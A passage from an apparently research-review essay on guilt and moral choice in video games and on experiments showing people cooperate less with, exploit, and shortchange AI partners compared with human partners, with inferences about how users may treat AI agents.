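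In an online experiment, Wagener and Melzer had 313 people watch or read about violence to test whether the distress depends on dark personality traits: Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and everyday sadism. People with darker traits liked violent games more and were more inclined to moral disengagement, but none of these characteristics changed how much distress the violence caused.

In their laboratory experiment, 69 people played either a violent or a non-violent version of a game. This time, people who scored low on dark traits felt significantly more distress after the violent version. Dark traits may matter only when people commit the violence themselves. But 69 people is a small sample for detecting such a difference, and a significant result in one experiment and a non-significant result in another don't establish that the effect differs between them.

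The laboratory experiment also found less distress among experienced players. Melzer and Holl describe a 2012 study by Gollwitzer and Melzer in which inexperienced players felt guiltier about unjustified violence than experienced players did. The five-day experiment suggests that practice explains part of this difference, but people also choose whether to play, and those who feel less distress may play more.

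Hartmann, Möller and Krause (2015), in *Factors underlying male and female use of violent video games*, offered students a trailer for a military shooter and warned them about its content. The 116 students who skipped it were more empathic than the 444 who watched it. Among those who watched, men expected to feel less guilt and more enjoyment playing the game than women did.

Guilt doesn't always affect what players do. Krcmar and Eden had people play "No Russian", the airport massacre mission. According to Melzer and Holl, participants who considered avoiding harm morally important felt guiltier, but this concern did not predict how many bullets they fired. The mission leaves little room for restraint, so the finding may not apply where people can stop.

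Researchers have competing ideas about how mental load affects guilt. Hartmann argues that during intense play, players may be too occupied to remind themselves that the characters aren't real, and so still feel guilty. Huang-Isherwood and Peña suggest that distracted players may be unable to reflect on their actions, and so feel less guilty. They also consider that moral disengagement may take so little effort that distraction makes no difference. The same uncertainty applies to a developer who swears at a coding agent an hour before a deadline. Her workload could keep her from remembering that the agent is software, or from noticing that she has been cruel.

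### How well the experiments measure guilt

The experiments show that guilt varies with the situation, but the levels are mostly low. In the department store game, even the thieves averaged 2.51 out of 5. Players of the virtual reality shooter averaged 1.89 on a scale that Ahn and Noh describe as running from 0 to 7.

Grizzard and colleagues had other participants write about either a time when they had felt particularly guilty or an ordinary day. Guilt averaged 5.79 in the first group and 3.75 in the second, a difference of 1.13 standard deviations and about twice the effect of the game. Participants who played terrorists averaged 4.55, only 0.80 points above the ordinary-day group, and a rough calculation from the published averages suggests that this gap could be due to chance. Part of the difference between the two game roles may therefore come from the participants who played UN soldiers,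 whose average of 3.24 was slightly below that of the ordinary-day group.

In self-reports, participants may also say what the researchers seem to expect. Someone who is asked, after playing a terrorist, whether she did something wrong can probably guess the hypothesis. Huang-Isherwood and Peña tried to prevent this with a cover story, and excluded people who were highly suspicious of the study's purpose.

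Physical measures avoid part of the problem. Hartmann cites brain scans by Mathiak and colleagues in which players' brain activity resembled what one would expect in similar real situations. During violent acts, activity fell in regions important for empathy. But such scans can't be used to distinguish guilt from other emotions, and the fall could mean that players were suppressing their empathy or concentrating on the game.

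When Grizzard and colleagues asked players at the end whether they had been a terrorist or a UN soldier, 30 of 98 gave the wrong answer or couldn't remember. The researchers excluded these players from the analysis, so their result applies to people who had paid attention to the story. In the department store game, where the enemies' clothes were either marked "POLICE" or unmarked, more than 90% of the players remembered their role, and Huang-Isherwood and Peña kept everyone in the analysis.

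Players in these experiments rarely choose the harm they do. A player assigned to defend a torture camp can reasonably hold the researcher responsible, which should reduce her guilt. But some people assigned to such a role would never choose it, and they may feel guiltier than the people who would. The low averages could therefore understate or overstate the guilt that people feel about cruelty they choose.

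The participants were mostly students, often ones who don't play shooters. In Huang-Isherwood and Peña's experiment, 85% of the participants were women, and the average experience with shooters was 1.65 on a scale from 1 to 5. Habitual players would probably report less guilt. Most of the experiments also use a single game, and several use *Operation Flashpoint*, so it is unclear how far the results apply to other kinds of harm, such as humiliation or deception.

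The finding that playing an unjustified role causes more guilt is fairly secure, because different research groups have obtained it with different games. Most of the findings about the victim rest on one experiment each, as does the finding that habituation carries over to a new game.

### Agents with names and memories, and people who use them every day

If the results for victims whose background players knew also hold for AI agents, people should feel guiltier about mistreating an agent that has a name, tastes and a past. The increase in guilt should be largest among empathic users. A product name alone may have little effect, since the players also learned about each victim's work and family.

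In the game experiment, the player knew things about the victim, whereas an AI agent's memory usually stores things about the user, such as her projects, her preferences and what she said last week. None of the game experiments varied how much the victim knew about the player. An agent that remembers the user might seem to her more like an acquaintance or more like a set of records.

If an agent has a memory, a user can no longer excuse an insult by telling herself that the agent will have forgotten it by tomorrow. But Hartmann and Vorderer found that hiding or distorting the consequences of violence didn't reduce guilt, so making consequences more visible may not increase it much. An agent that objects to insults might have a larger effect, since some participants hesitated when the Learner protested. This assumes that written protests work as well as spoken ones.

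Users of AI agents also act as themselves, not as a villain in a story. Players felt guiltier when they saw in-game actions as their own, so this should make a user feel worse about bullying a chatbot than a player feels about a comparable act by her character, unless the user tells herself that she is only testing the chatbot. In Hartmann and Vorderer's experiment, thinking of the situation as "just an experiment" was associated with less guilt.

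For people who use agents every day, the five-day experiment predicts that guilt about harsh treatment will fade within days and won't fully return when they switch to another agent. Users who habitually abuse an assistant might therefore not treat it more gently after the company gives it a new name and voice. The prediction applies only to people who repeatedly do something they feel guilty about, so someone who has been polite to an agent for a year could be as uncomfortable as a newcomer the first time she loses her temper.

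Researchers can't test this by comparing heavy users with light users, because people who feel bad about how they treat an agent may use it less, just as the more empathic students skipped the violent trailer. They would need to follow the same users over several weeks. They could also give some users an agent with a personal history that grows over time. With daily contact, these users would learn more of the kind of details that made players feel guilty about shooting a character, but they would also have more chances to get used to treating the agent badly. The game experiments tested these two influences separately, so they don't show which is stronger.

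## What players choose when a game lets them be good or evil

In most of the guilt experiments, researchers decided who would play the terrorist. Many commercial games let players decide whether to be good or evil, and their developers can count what people choose.

*Infamous: Second Son*, about a graffiti artist with superpowers, is a typical moral choice game. When an enemy surrenders, the player can kill him or, with some difficulty, restrain him and earn good karma points. The points change the story. According to the magazine Kill Screen, a hero with good karma heals his injured tribe and rejoins it in the end, while one with bad karma becomes an outcast and destroys the tribe's reservation.

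Many games display the score on a morality meter, a bar that runs from good to evil. *Morality Meters and Their Impacts on Moral Choices in Videogames* (Formosa, Ryan and colleagues, 2021) traces the scoring of morality back to *Ultima IV* in 1985. It also repeats the common complaint that meters add up acts that don't belong on one scale. In *Fallout 3*, for example, a mass murderer can repair his reputation by giving bottled water to beggars.

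*It's a terrible choice to make but also a necessary one* (Wright and Denisova, 2024) describes other games in which companions judge the player less openly, approving or disapproving of what the player does, sometimes through a hidden score. It also describes games that put a timer on moral decisions.

Games tend to define good in similar ways, whatever their morality system. They usually treat non-violent solutions as good, and betraying friends or acting purely for profit as evil, according to *You're Just Gonna Be Nice* (Lange, 2014). But they may still pay the player for a selfless act, so a record of good choices can include some that players made for the money. Melzer and Holl add that a recorded choice may also be an experiment, a joke or an accident.

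### What the developers counted

In all the published counts for *Fable* and *Mass Effect*, most players chose to be good, but the size of that majority varies a lot. In *Mass Effect*, a science fiction series, the player controls Commander Shepard, who is trying to save the galaxy and can behave as a considerate "Paragon" or a ruthless "Renegade".

Lange quotes the *Fable* figure from a talk by the game's designer, Peter Molyneux. The highest *Mass Effect* figure, reported in *It's official* (Blake, 2020), comes from a tweet by John Ebenger, a former cinematic designer on the series. *Two thirds of you played Mass Effect 3 as a paragon* (Totilo, 2013) covers statistics that the developer, BioWare, released at a fan convention. Eight years later, BioWare published counts of individual decisions, which Windows Central reported in *The Mass Effect Legendary Edition stats prove gamers are softies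 at heart* (2021).

| Game | Reported result | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| *Fable* | About 10% played the evil side | Molyneux's remark to an audience, 2013 |
| *Mass Effect* | "Something like 92%" were Paragons | Ebenger's tweet, February 2020 |
| *Mass Effect 3* | 64.5% Paragon, 35.5% Renegade | BioWare's statistics, March 2013 |
| *Mass Effect Legendary Edition* | 93% spared an alien queen; 68% punched a reporter | BioWare's infographic, July 2021 |

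The two designers' figures are the least reliable. Molyneux was teasing his audience for being "sickeningly" nice, and he didn't say what counted as playing the evil side. Ebenger gave an approximate number for a series he no longer worked on and didn't say which game he meant. BioWare's figures are more reliable, but according to PC Gamer's *Mass Effect* article, the 2021 data came without supporting information, so nobody can distinguish first playthroughs from repeat ones.

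Replays may explain much of the gap between 92% and 64.5%. TechSpot (2020) suggests that the Renegade share in *Mass Effect 3* could include repeat playthroughs, in which people try the other side. The Paragon and Renegade shares also add up to 100%, so players who mixed the two styles had no category of their own, and some may have been counted as Renegades.

Being a Renegade also isn't the same as being evil. David Simkins, who interviewed players about ethical decisions in games, told Kill Screen that the choice was between "naughty and nice", since Shepard fights to save the galaxy either way. According to Totilo's article, nearly everyone who played *Mass Effect 3* cured the genophage, a biological weapon that had left an alien species almost unable to have children, so most Renegades must have cured it too.

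In the 2021 figures, the share of players who chose the kinder option varied widely between decisions. The alien queen is the last of a species that once nearly wiped out galactic civilization, and 93% of players let her live, though some veterans may have known that she would become a useful ally. Only 4% let a companion's people exile her. But 68% punched an annoying reporter instead of calmly answering her questions. If the same people faced both the queen and the reporter, at least 61% of them spared the queen and hit the reporter. The choice about the reporter may better predict how people treat chatbots, because most abuse of chatbots is closer to lashing out at someone irritating than to exterminating a species.

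### First and later playthroughs

Lange surveyed players to find out what the developers' totals don't show. She recruited 1,067 people through Twitter, Reddit and a gaming blog, and asked how they usually play games with moral choices. About 39% said they play such a game only once, and 60% said they play it more than once.

| Playthrough | Good | Neutral or choice by choice | Evil |
|---|---|---|---|
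| Only playthrough | 59% | 39% | 5% |
| First of several | 63% | 27% | 9% |
| Second | 16% | 35% | 49% |

(The published figures for people who play once add up to 103%.)

Among people who replay games, evil is about five times as common on the second playthrough as on the first. If everyone in Lange's survey who replays games did so exactly once, roughly 7% of first playthroughs would be evil, compared with roughly 23% of all playthroughs. A studio that counted every playthrough would therefore report about three times as much evil from the same players as one that counted only the first. The difference would be smaller among ordinary players, who replay less. Only 1% of Lange's respondents said they don't finish their games, whereas by the figure she cites, 42% of *Mass Effect 3* players completed the game.

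Most people in the survey also said they follow their own morals the first time they play a game. Of those who play only once, 65% said they usually or always do what they would do in real life. Of those who replay games, 80% said they usually or always follow their real morality the first time.

Many players said curiosity guided their second run, because they wanted to see what they had missed or where a different choice would lead. Some also seem to distance themselves from the evil character. Among men who replay games, 63 switch from a male to a female character, and 65% of them play the second run as evil. Of the 166 who play a man both times, 44% do. The men chose whether to switch, so the new character may not make evil easier. Those who switch may want the second run to be as different as possible.

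Players' curiosity about evil choices has limits. In the survey, 43% said they had refused to do something in a game because it was too vile. Many would not kill the young girls in *BioShock* or set off a nuclear bomb in *Fallout 3*. But 31% said they had never felt guilty about anything they had done in a game, and 90% thought it was fair for games to reward villainy.

Lange warns that her sample may not represent players in general. It was 88% male, and some people didn't understand which kind of game she meant. Respondents also described their habits from memory, and people who think of themselves as decent may forget some of their evil choices. The difference between first and later playthroughs is probably more reliable than the exact percentages, because this bias would affect answers about both.

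### What players did when researchers were recording

In *Mirrored morality*, Weaver and Lewis (2012) recorded 75 people playing the first act of *Fallout 3*, a game set after a nuclear war, and coded each moral decision rather than relying on players' memory. Most players made moral choices and treated the characters much as they would treat real people. Those who behaved antisocially felt guiltier but enjoyed the game no less, which doesn't fit well with Hartmann's claim that guilt reduces enjoyment.

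In an interview for Popular Science's *Want to Dominate The Game?* (2012), Weaver described the participants who behaved immorally as experienced players of *Fallout 3* or similar games who made whatever decisions would strengthen their character. This fits Lange's finding about second playthroughs but suggests a different motive, a desire to win more than curiosity about evil.

Players can also make good choices for strategic reasons. Melzer and Holl describe a study by Krcmar and Cingel in which people thought aloud while playing *Fallout 3*. Their reasoning was moral 54% of the time and strategic 46% of the time. One strategic reason for helping a character was to earn money, though telemetry would record that help as kindness.

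In a 2012 paper, Joeckel, Bowman and Dogruel studied which values guide these choices. According to kksgandhi's reading notes on the paper, *Moral Intuitions And Video Game Decisions* (2022), participants believed they were evaluating a game. They went through six scenarios, one for each of five moral values (avoiding harm, fairness, loyalty, respect for authority and purity) and one neutral. Melzer and Holl report that participants who held a value strongly were less likely to violate it, while those who cared little about it chose more or less at random.

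A player who doesn't care about fairness chooses at random rather than being good by default. Nothing draws him to cheating or stops him, so he cheats about half the time. If AI users are similar, those who see nothing at stake in how they treat a chatbot won't necessarily be cruel to it. Their behaviour will depend on their mood, their habits and what they want from it.

#### Androids and time pressure

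*Detroit: Become Human* offers data on a much larger scale. The player controls three androids and, after each chapter, can see a flowchart with the percentage of players worldwide who took each path. In *Rise of the machines*, Holl (2019) explains that she had to play every possible outcome at least once to reveal its percentage, and that she planned for three coders to judge which decisions were moral. In an early scene, 64% of players rescued a fish from a broken aquarium, 6% examined it but left it on the floor, and 30% never examined it.

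Holl and Melzer (2021), in *Moral Minds in Gaming*, classed 73% of the decisions in the game they studied as morally relevant. Players mostly chose the moral option, and did so more often under time pressure and when nonhuman characters were involved.

The game is written to produce the result for nonhuman characters, so the result is less encouraging for AI agents than it sounds. The game's androids look human and can develop feelings and free will, and one storyline is about their uprising against human control. The player controls an android too, so she may spare another android out of loyalty to her own side. At most, the result shows that people still feel moral concern for a character called a machine when the story portrays it as a person.

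The worldwide percentages have other weaknesses. Holl didn't know how many people they covered or how the game counted repeated chapters. People who buy a game about moral decisions may also care more about such decisions than most people do.

A laboratory study avoids some of these problems. In *To Kill or Not to Kill*, Holl and Melzer had 101 people play three chapters of *Detroit* containing up to 13 moral decisions. Participants chose the moral option 69% of the time. They significantly favored the moral option in eight of the decisions and the immoral option in two.

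Players again made moral choices more often when there was a timer (72% of choices) than when there wasn't (65.5%). This fits the idea that people's first impulse is to be decent and that they need time to talk themselves out of it. But the game determines which decisions have a timer, so the timed ones may have had a more obvious right answer. Response time was related to the choice in only two of the five decisions without a timer.

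Before playing, some participants read a description of their character as moral or immoral, but this made no difference to their choices. Similarly, the villain's backstory had no significant indirect effect on guilt in *Heavy Rain*. In *Moral Decision-Making in Video Games*, Holl (2022) calls the results for empathy and for a general tendency toward moral disengagement inconclusive, for both choices and later guilt. Empathic players felt more guilt in the shooting experiments, so empathy may affect how people feel about harm more than whether they choose it.

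### Are players good by default?

Across the studies, most people chose the good option most of the time, at least on a first playthrough. Probably not all of them did so out of moral concern for the characters.

Players may choose good because games reward it more. Lange's respondents generally thought the good path was the most rewarding, and 23% said that games usually punish evil. Some games also give their strongest powers only to players who commit fully to one side, which would lead players with a slight preference for good to choose it consistently. But the rewards don't always favour good. One respondent noted that evil earns far more money in *Fable*. Others recalled a scene in *Heavy Rain* in which a father must kill a stranger to get a clue to where his kidnapped son is. Some spared the man, even though they didn't know whether they could still find the boy.

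Ryan, McEwan and colleagues (2023), in *The Great Fire*, directly tested the influence of scores and other players. They built their own game so they could change one feature at a time. It is about an usher in a 1940s Australian cinema who has to deal with a violent villain, and the player can, for example, steal from a sleeping man, kick a harmless dog, or sacrifice one child to save three. Formosa and colleagues report that 42 students played a version without a meter, and that in every decision but one, most chose the option the researchers had classed as intuitively right. The students split evenly on whether to kill their likeable boss to save three strangers.

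Other participants played with a meter that reversed the labels, so that kicking the dog earned 15 points for "Good". Ryan and colleagues found that the reversed labels tended not to change choices when right and wrong were clear. *Good vs evil* (Thwaites, 2023) quotes Ryan as saying that about 10% of players will steal regardless of the label. When a decision was morally ambiguous, however, people tended to follow the meter if it had agreed with their intuitions earlier.

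Players can't spend the points in *The Great Fire*, so the experiment tests the effect of a label and a score better than the effect of a valuable reward. However, the usher can get money by stealing, and most players chose not to steal. Rewards therefore seem too weak to explain clear-cut choices, though they may matter for ambiguous ones.

Interviews with 25 students who had played with a morality meter turned up some exceptions. One student knew he probably shouldn't steal, but saw that theft earned good points and thought, "why not?" He took the label as permission, and a chatbot user might similarly take the absence of a ban in a company's rules as a sign that abuse is fine.

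#### Wanting the proper story

A second explanation is that people want to see the main story, which is about a hero. In Lange's survey, 82% named story as their chief motivation in such games. Simkins thinks BioWare failed to make the Renegade Shepard a compelling character. Andy Boyan, who surveyed *Mass Effect* players, told Kill Screen that people who have put 90 hours or more into a game may avoid choices that could ruin the ending.

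This explanation is harder to rule out. It explains why many people plan a good first playthrough and an evil second one. It fits some of the laboratory results less well, because participants in *The Great Fire* had invested only about half an hour, and nothing suggests that kicking the dog would have spoiled the plot. But they were also playing the hero of a story, and none of these studies removed the story to see whether players would choose differently.

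In one scene of *Spec Ops: The Line*, an angry crowd throws stones at the player, who can shoot people or scare them off without killing anyone, but players aren't told about the second option. According to statistics quoted in Lange's article, 31.6% of players had the achievement for shooting and 22% had the one for holding back. If no one earned both by replaying the scene, about 41% of players with either achievement had held back. Some of the high percentages of good choices in other games may therefore depend on players noticing the good option because it is shown and labeled on the screen.

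#### Fans and other players

Lange also suspects that fan communities press players to spare popular characters, which could help explain why so few people let Shepard's companion go into exile, though fondness for her would have the same effect. Ryan and colleagues tested a milder social influence by showing players what percentage of others had chosen each option. Players went along with the majority when a decision was morally ambiguous. Pressure from fans can't explain why students in a laboratory wouldn't rob a sleeping man in a game they had never heard of, although the students may have wanted to make a good impression on the researchers.

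#### Curiosity or fading guilt

Curiosity is a good explanation for evil replays, since many players give it as their reason. In Formosa and colleagues' interviews, one student said he always follows his conscience on the first run and might test his boundaries on the second. But the five-day experiment suggests that guilt may also fade with repetition, which could make evil easier the second time even for players who aren't curious. Third and later playthroughs could help separate these explanations, because curiosity should run out once a player has seen the evil storyline, while faded guilt should keep cruelty easy. Lange's survey didn't ask about those playthroughs, so it can't tell the two apart.

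### When there is no story

What these results predict for AI agents depends on why players are good. Researchers haven't settled that, so the following is inference.

The percentages won't carry over to AI agents. A moral choice game stops the player and offers an evil option that takes no more effort than the good one. A chatbot user has to think of an insult and type it, so mistreatment should be much rarer per message than evil is per decision in a game. But a game contains a limited number of moral decisions, while someone who works with an agent every day has thousands of chances to lose her temper.

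If players are good mainly because they want the hero's story, most of that motive disappears when they use an AI agent for a task with no story, such as editing a spreadsheet. This predicts that users will treat agents worse than players treat characters, except in role-play, which does have a story. If players are good because they respond to characters as social beings, the lack of a story should matter much less, as long as the agent still seems like someone who can be wronged. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same agent, with a story for only one group, and giving both groups the same reasons to get angry.

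Rewards still matter with AI agents, though in another form, because users want the agent to do something for them. According to Popular Science, characters in games built around objectives become obstacles between the player and the goal. A developer trying to fix a bug is in a similar position. She may use politeness or threats depending on which she thinks gets better code, so her choice would reveal little about her moral concern for the agent. Pressure from fans should mostly disappear, because other people seldom see the conversation.

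Curiosity is likely to be a stronger motive for mistreating AI agents than for being evil in story games, and people are likely to act on it sooner. Players of *Mass Effect* put off being evil because they want to see the proper story first, but a chatbot has no such story. It is more like the *Grand Theft Auto* games, in which a player can shoot at pedestrians from a rooftop, die, and start again more or less where she left off. According to Popular Science, much of the violence in such games comes from the lack of consequences, and from curiosity more than malice. Someone who tries being cruel to a chatbot can likewise start over in a new conversation, unless the agent remembers the old one.

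If curiosity is the main cause of harsh treatment, people will probably test an agent's reactions in their first sessions, lose interest, and perhaps start again when a new model comes out. If fading guilt is the main cause, harsh treatment will probably become more common the longer people use agents.

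## Experiments that compare how people treat AI partners and human partners

Game studies seldom compare how people treat a character with how they treat a real person, so they can't show how much worse people treat the character. In experiments with artificial partners, some participants deal with a person and others with a machine that acts the same way. Researchers then compare the two groups' generosity, trust and guilt.

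### The pooled results

Zhou and colleagues averaged the results of 146 such studies, published between 2003 and 2024, in a meta-analysis. In each study, the human and artificial partners matched in role and performance but could differ in voice and appearance. In some studies, a program secretly played the human partner too, so the two groups of participants could face the same behaviour and differ only in whether they believed their partner was human.

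Without this matching, someone who shares less with a clumsy robot might be reacting to its clumsiness rather than to the fact that it is a robot. But real AI agents seem to provoke users most often by failing at something, and matching leaves those failures out.

| Response to the partner | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial behaviour, such as sharing money | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 | 9 |
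| Moral engagement, including guilt | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 | 8 |
| Holding the partner responsible | −0.51 | −0.72 to −0.30 | 12 |
| Strategic choices in economic games | −0.09 | −0.18 to 0.01 | 13 |
| Acting on trust in the partner | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 | 18 |

A negative g means that the artificial partner got less than the human one. If we pick at random one person who faced a human and one who faced a machine, a g of −0.65 means that the person who faced the human is the more generous of the two about 68% of the time, compared with 50% if the partner made no difference. For moral engagement, the figure is about 60%. The gap in moral engagement is somewhat smaller than the gap in guilt in the shooting games, where playing the unjustified role rather than the justified one raised guilt by about half a standard deviation.

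People relied on machines about as much as on humans and played strategic games against both in much the same way, but they were less kind to machines. One typical measure of kindness is the dictator game, in which a participant divides a sum of money and the partner has no say. The distinction between kindness and strategy is partly a matter of judgement, because Zhou and colleagues sorted the responses into types after extracting them from the studies, and a strategic choice can also reflect a sense of fairness.

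The two moral results come from only nine and eight studies. The studies agree closely, but Zhou and colleagues searched only peer-reviewed work and checked for publication bias only where they had at least ten studies, so they checked neither of these results. If researchers who found no difference were less likely to publish, the true gaps are smaller than reported. The analysis also includes no studies of generative AI, because none that the search found met the criteria, and most of the included experiments involved a single short encounter.

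Participants were more satisfied with the interaction when their opponent was artificial rather than human (g = 0.49, from six studies), a smaller result that may bear on cruelty. When they cooperated, whether the partner was artificial or human made no difference to their satisfaction. Perhaps people are more comfortable with conflict when it can't upset their opponent.

### Taking advantage of a cooperative machine

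People might be less kind to machines because they expect machines to be selfish and want to protect themselves. Or they might expect machines to cooperate and see a chance to profit from that. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine online experiments designed to separate these explanations. Participants played a game once for real money, against either an anonymous person or an AI agent that imitated how people had played. They were also asked what they expected the other player to do.

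The clearest result comes from the Trust game, which 403 people played. The first player could end the game, which gave both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player then chose between 70 points each and 100 points for herself with none for her partner. Each point was worth two cents, so betraying a trusting partner earned her an extra 60 cents.

Among second players, 75% chose the equal split when the trusting partner was human, compared with 34% when it was an AI agent. Fear that the AI would act selfishly can't explain the difference, because the partner had already cooperated. Similar shares of second players had also expected cooperation from the AI (83%) and from a human (79%).

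First players trusted the AI about as often as they trusted a human (78% and 74%). They could not exploit anyone. A first player who expects the other to share does best by trusting, which also serves the common interest.

| Game | What betraying a cooperative partner pays | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | 100 points instead of 70 | 75% | 34% |
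| Prisoner's Dilemma | 100 points instead of 70 | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 100 points instead of 70 | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 50 points instead of 100 | 86% | 80% |
| Reciprocity, last move | $2 instead of $1 | 43% | 22% |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the Stag Hunt, both players choose at the same time. If both betray each other, they get 30 points each in the Prisoner's Dilemma and nothing in Chicken. In these two games, participants again expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from a human, but cooperated with it less. The evidence for these two differences is weaker than for the one in the Trust game. Karpus and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference in one direction only, and both results would narrowly miss significance in the more usual two-tailed test (p = 0.055 and 0.051).

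The Stag Hunt tested whether some people might have a different motive, the desire to beat a machine. A player who betrays a cooperative partner finishes ahead of the partner but earns 50 fewer points than she would by cooperating, so someone who mainly wants to win should still betray. Few participants did, and the difference between human and AI partners was not significant. Participants seem to have cared more about the money they earned than about beating their partner.

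In the last experiment, Karpus and colleagues looked at what people do to a partner who has been kind to them. The Reciprocity game has up to three moves:

1. The first player stops the game or continues, which makes sense only if she expects kindness from the other player.
2. The second player stops or continues. Continuing puts her own payoff at risk, and she can't gain anything by it.
3. The first player chooses between $1 for each of them and $2 for herself with nothing for the other.

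Everyone who reaches the third move knows that the second player has taken a risk for the first player's benefit. Even so, 57% of participants took everything from a human, and 78% did so from an AI.

Participants who exploited the AI also felt significantly less guilty than those who exploited a human, and this comparison probably understates the difference. People who expect to feel guilty are likely to spare a human partner, so the 28 participants who exploited a human were presumably those least prone to guilt. The 40 who exploited an AI probably included some who would have felt too guilty to exploit a person.

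One defence of these participants is that an AI has no use for money, so taking 60 cents from it may deprive nobody. Karpus and colleagues themselves say that exploiting a machine without feelings may often be rational. They tried to address this in replications where half of the participants learned that the AI earned money for an institution. Exploitation persisted in the Trust game but was weaker than before in Chicken, for reasons the researchers couldn't fully explain. An institution is less personal than an individual, however, and they concede that an AI playing for a particular person would be a better test.

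A third of second players gave up 60 cents to be fair to a machine, though some of this may be habit or caution. Across the games, people who cooperated with an AI were more likely to give selfish reasons than people who cooperated with a human, who more often mentioned the mutual benefit. The percentages in the table may therefore understate the moral gap.

Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, describe this pattern as one of unequal obligations, in which people may expect an artificial partner to cooperate but feel less bound to cooperate in return. This description fits the pooled results well, since trusting a machine is often in a person's interest and sharing with it usually isn't.

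### The United States and Japan

The participants in the 2021 experiments came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. Later work suggests that their behaviour isn't universal. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) had people in the United States and Japan play two of the classic games. The Americans cooperated significantly less with artificial agents than with humans, but the participants in Japan didn't show the tendency to exploit artificial agents.

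The researchers suspect that guilt explains the difference, according to *Philosophy*, a news item from LMU, the Munich university where Karpus works. People in the West felt remorse when they exploited a person but not a machine, while people in Japan felt equally guilty about both. One possible reason is Japan's long tradition of animism, in which objects can have spirits. But the researchers compared only two countries, so almost any difference between them could be responsible.

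If the result holds, it limits what the game research can predict, because most of that research also studied Western students. It also counts against the idea that people feel less guilt toward machines simply because they understand what a machine is, since the Japanese participants presumably knew that the agent was artificial too.

### Bargaining with players labelled as AI

In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) used groups of three to test whether people would leave an AI out altogether if they could deal with someone else, which two-player games can't show. They analysed data from 2,234 people in the United States. The screen labelled each opponent as Human or AI, but real people made every decision, and no participant knew how they were labelled on the others' screens.

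Each group of three had two minutes to divide 12 points. Any two players could settle the division by agreeing on it for ten seconds, even if it gave the third player nothing. A point was worth £0.255 at first and steadily lost value until it was worth nothing. Groups played ten rounds with the same members and labels.

In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned an average of £0.725 a round, about 18% (0.44 standard deviations) less than the £0.879 earned by players labelled Human. Opening offers already favoured players labelled Human. When players labelled Human faced one opponent of each kind, they offered 3.3 points to the Human and 2.4 to the AI. An equal division would have given each opponent 4. Players labelled AI made almost the same distinction, as expected, since they didn't know their own label.

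Players labelled AI were included in 83.5% of the final deals, and players labelled Human in 88.2%. Godazgar and colleagues estimate that this difference explains 29% of the earnings gap between the two groups, and that the other 71% comes from the worse terms that players labelled AI got when they were included. People seem to have been fairly willing to deal with an AI if it accepted less. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, by contrast, women earned less than men mostly because other players left them out.

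Half of the groups learned that an AI player might be making decisions on behalf of a person. This made no clear difference to the gap between how people treated AI and human players, although it should have narrowed the gap if people shortchange machines because no person loses out. The gap was £0.160 when the AI supposedly acted for itself and £0.148 when it supposedly acted for someone else. The estimate is imprecise, and the data are compatible with the information having closed about half the gap or widened it somewhat. Godazgar and colleagues also cite earlier bargaining studies in which people responded more favourably once they understood that a human would benefit.

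The experiment is large, and it isolates the effect of the label unusually well because the players behind both labels were the same kind of people under the same rules. Only 9% of participants said afterwards that they had doubted whether the AI players were real. But participants may have made lower offers to AIs as a bargaining strategy, expecting them to settle for less, rather than out of lower moral concern. Karpus and colleagues measured expectations and could rule out this sort of explanation, but Godazgar and colleagues could not. Dropout adds further uncertainty, since about a third of the 3,249 people who joined a group are missing from the analysis.

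### When the label made no difference

Two of the same researchers also worked on an experiment that found the opposite. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026), 236 people played a public goods game in groups of four. Each group had three participants and one program, which the researchers presented as either a human or an AI.

In each of ten rounds, every member received 100 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four members, so every member, including the contributor, received 0.375 tokens for each token contributed. A player therefore earned the most by contributing nothing, even though the group earned the most when everyone contributed everything.

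Mutzner and colleagues had predicted that people would contribute less when the fourth member was an AI. They found no detectable difference, and a further test indicated that any effect of the label was smaller than 5 tokens in 100. The best predictors of a participant's contribution were the group's contributions in the previous round and the participant's own earlier contributions. The label also made no difference when participants later played a Prisoner's Dilemma with another member of the group. Nearly a fifth of the participants had doubts about the make-up of their group, but excluding them didn't change the findings.

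Differences between the two games could explain the different results. In the public goods game, players saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell what the AI had done or reward and punish it separately. Mutzner and colleagues think this is why the label had no effect. Another possible reason is that a player who kept her tokens to spite or exploit the AI would have taken just as much from each of the two other people. In the bargaining game, a player could lower the AI's share without changing the human's.

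Most conversations with a chatbot are more like the bargaining game, in that the user can single out the machine. An agent on a team, such as one that answers questions in a company's group chat, might get some protection from the people around it. This is an inference, and it may not hold for rudeness, which is easier to aim at one member of a group than a refusal to contribute is.

An agent's behaviour can also at least partly offset the effect of what people believe about it. Yasseri and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment in which people repeatedly played the Prisoner's Dilemma with a human or a bot and were told, truthfully or falsely, which it was. The bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but lost this advantage when participants knew they were bots.

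People usually cooperate less with machines than with other people, a gap known as the "machine penalty". In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) found that language-model agents overcame this penalty when they acted fairly, but not when they acted selfishly or altruistically. The altruistic agents' failure is what one would expect from the exploitation experiments, because a partner who gives unconditionally is the easiest to take from. Most commercial assistants help without asking for anything in return, so they probably resemble the altruistic agents more than the fair ones.

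### Watching someone attack a robot

Economic games measure stinginess. To study reactions to cruelty, researchers have mostly shown people someone else being cruel to a machine.

In *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), 201 people each watched one of three videos, all about 35 seconds long. In one, a person tore the legs off a spider-like robot one at a time. In the other two, people laughed as they kicked and pushed a two-legged robot or a humanoid robot until it fell over. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports further measurements that appear to come from the same 201 people, and so from the same experiment.

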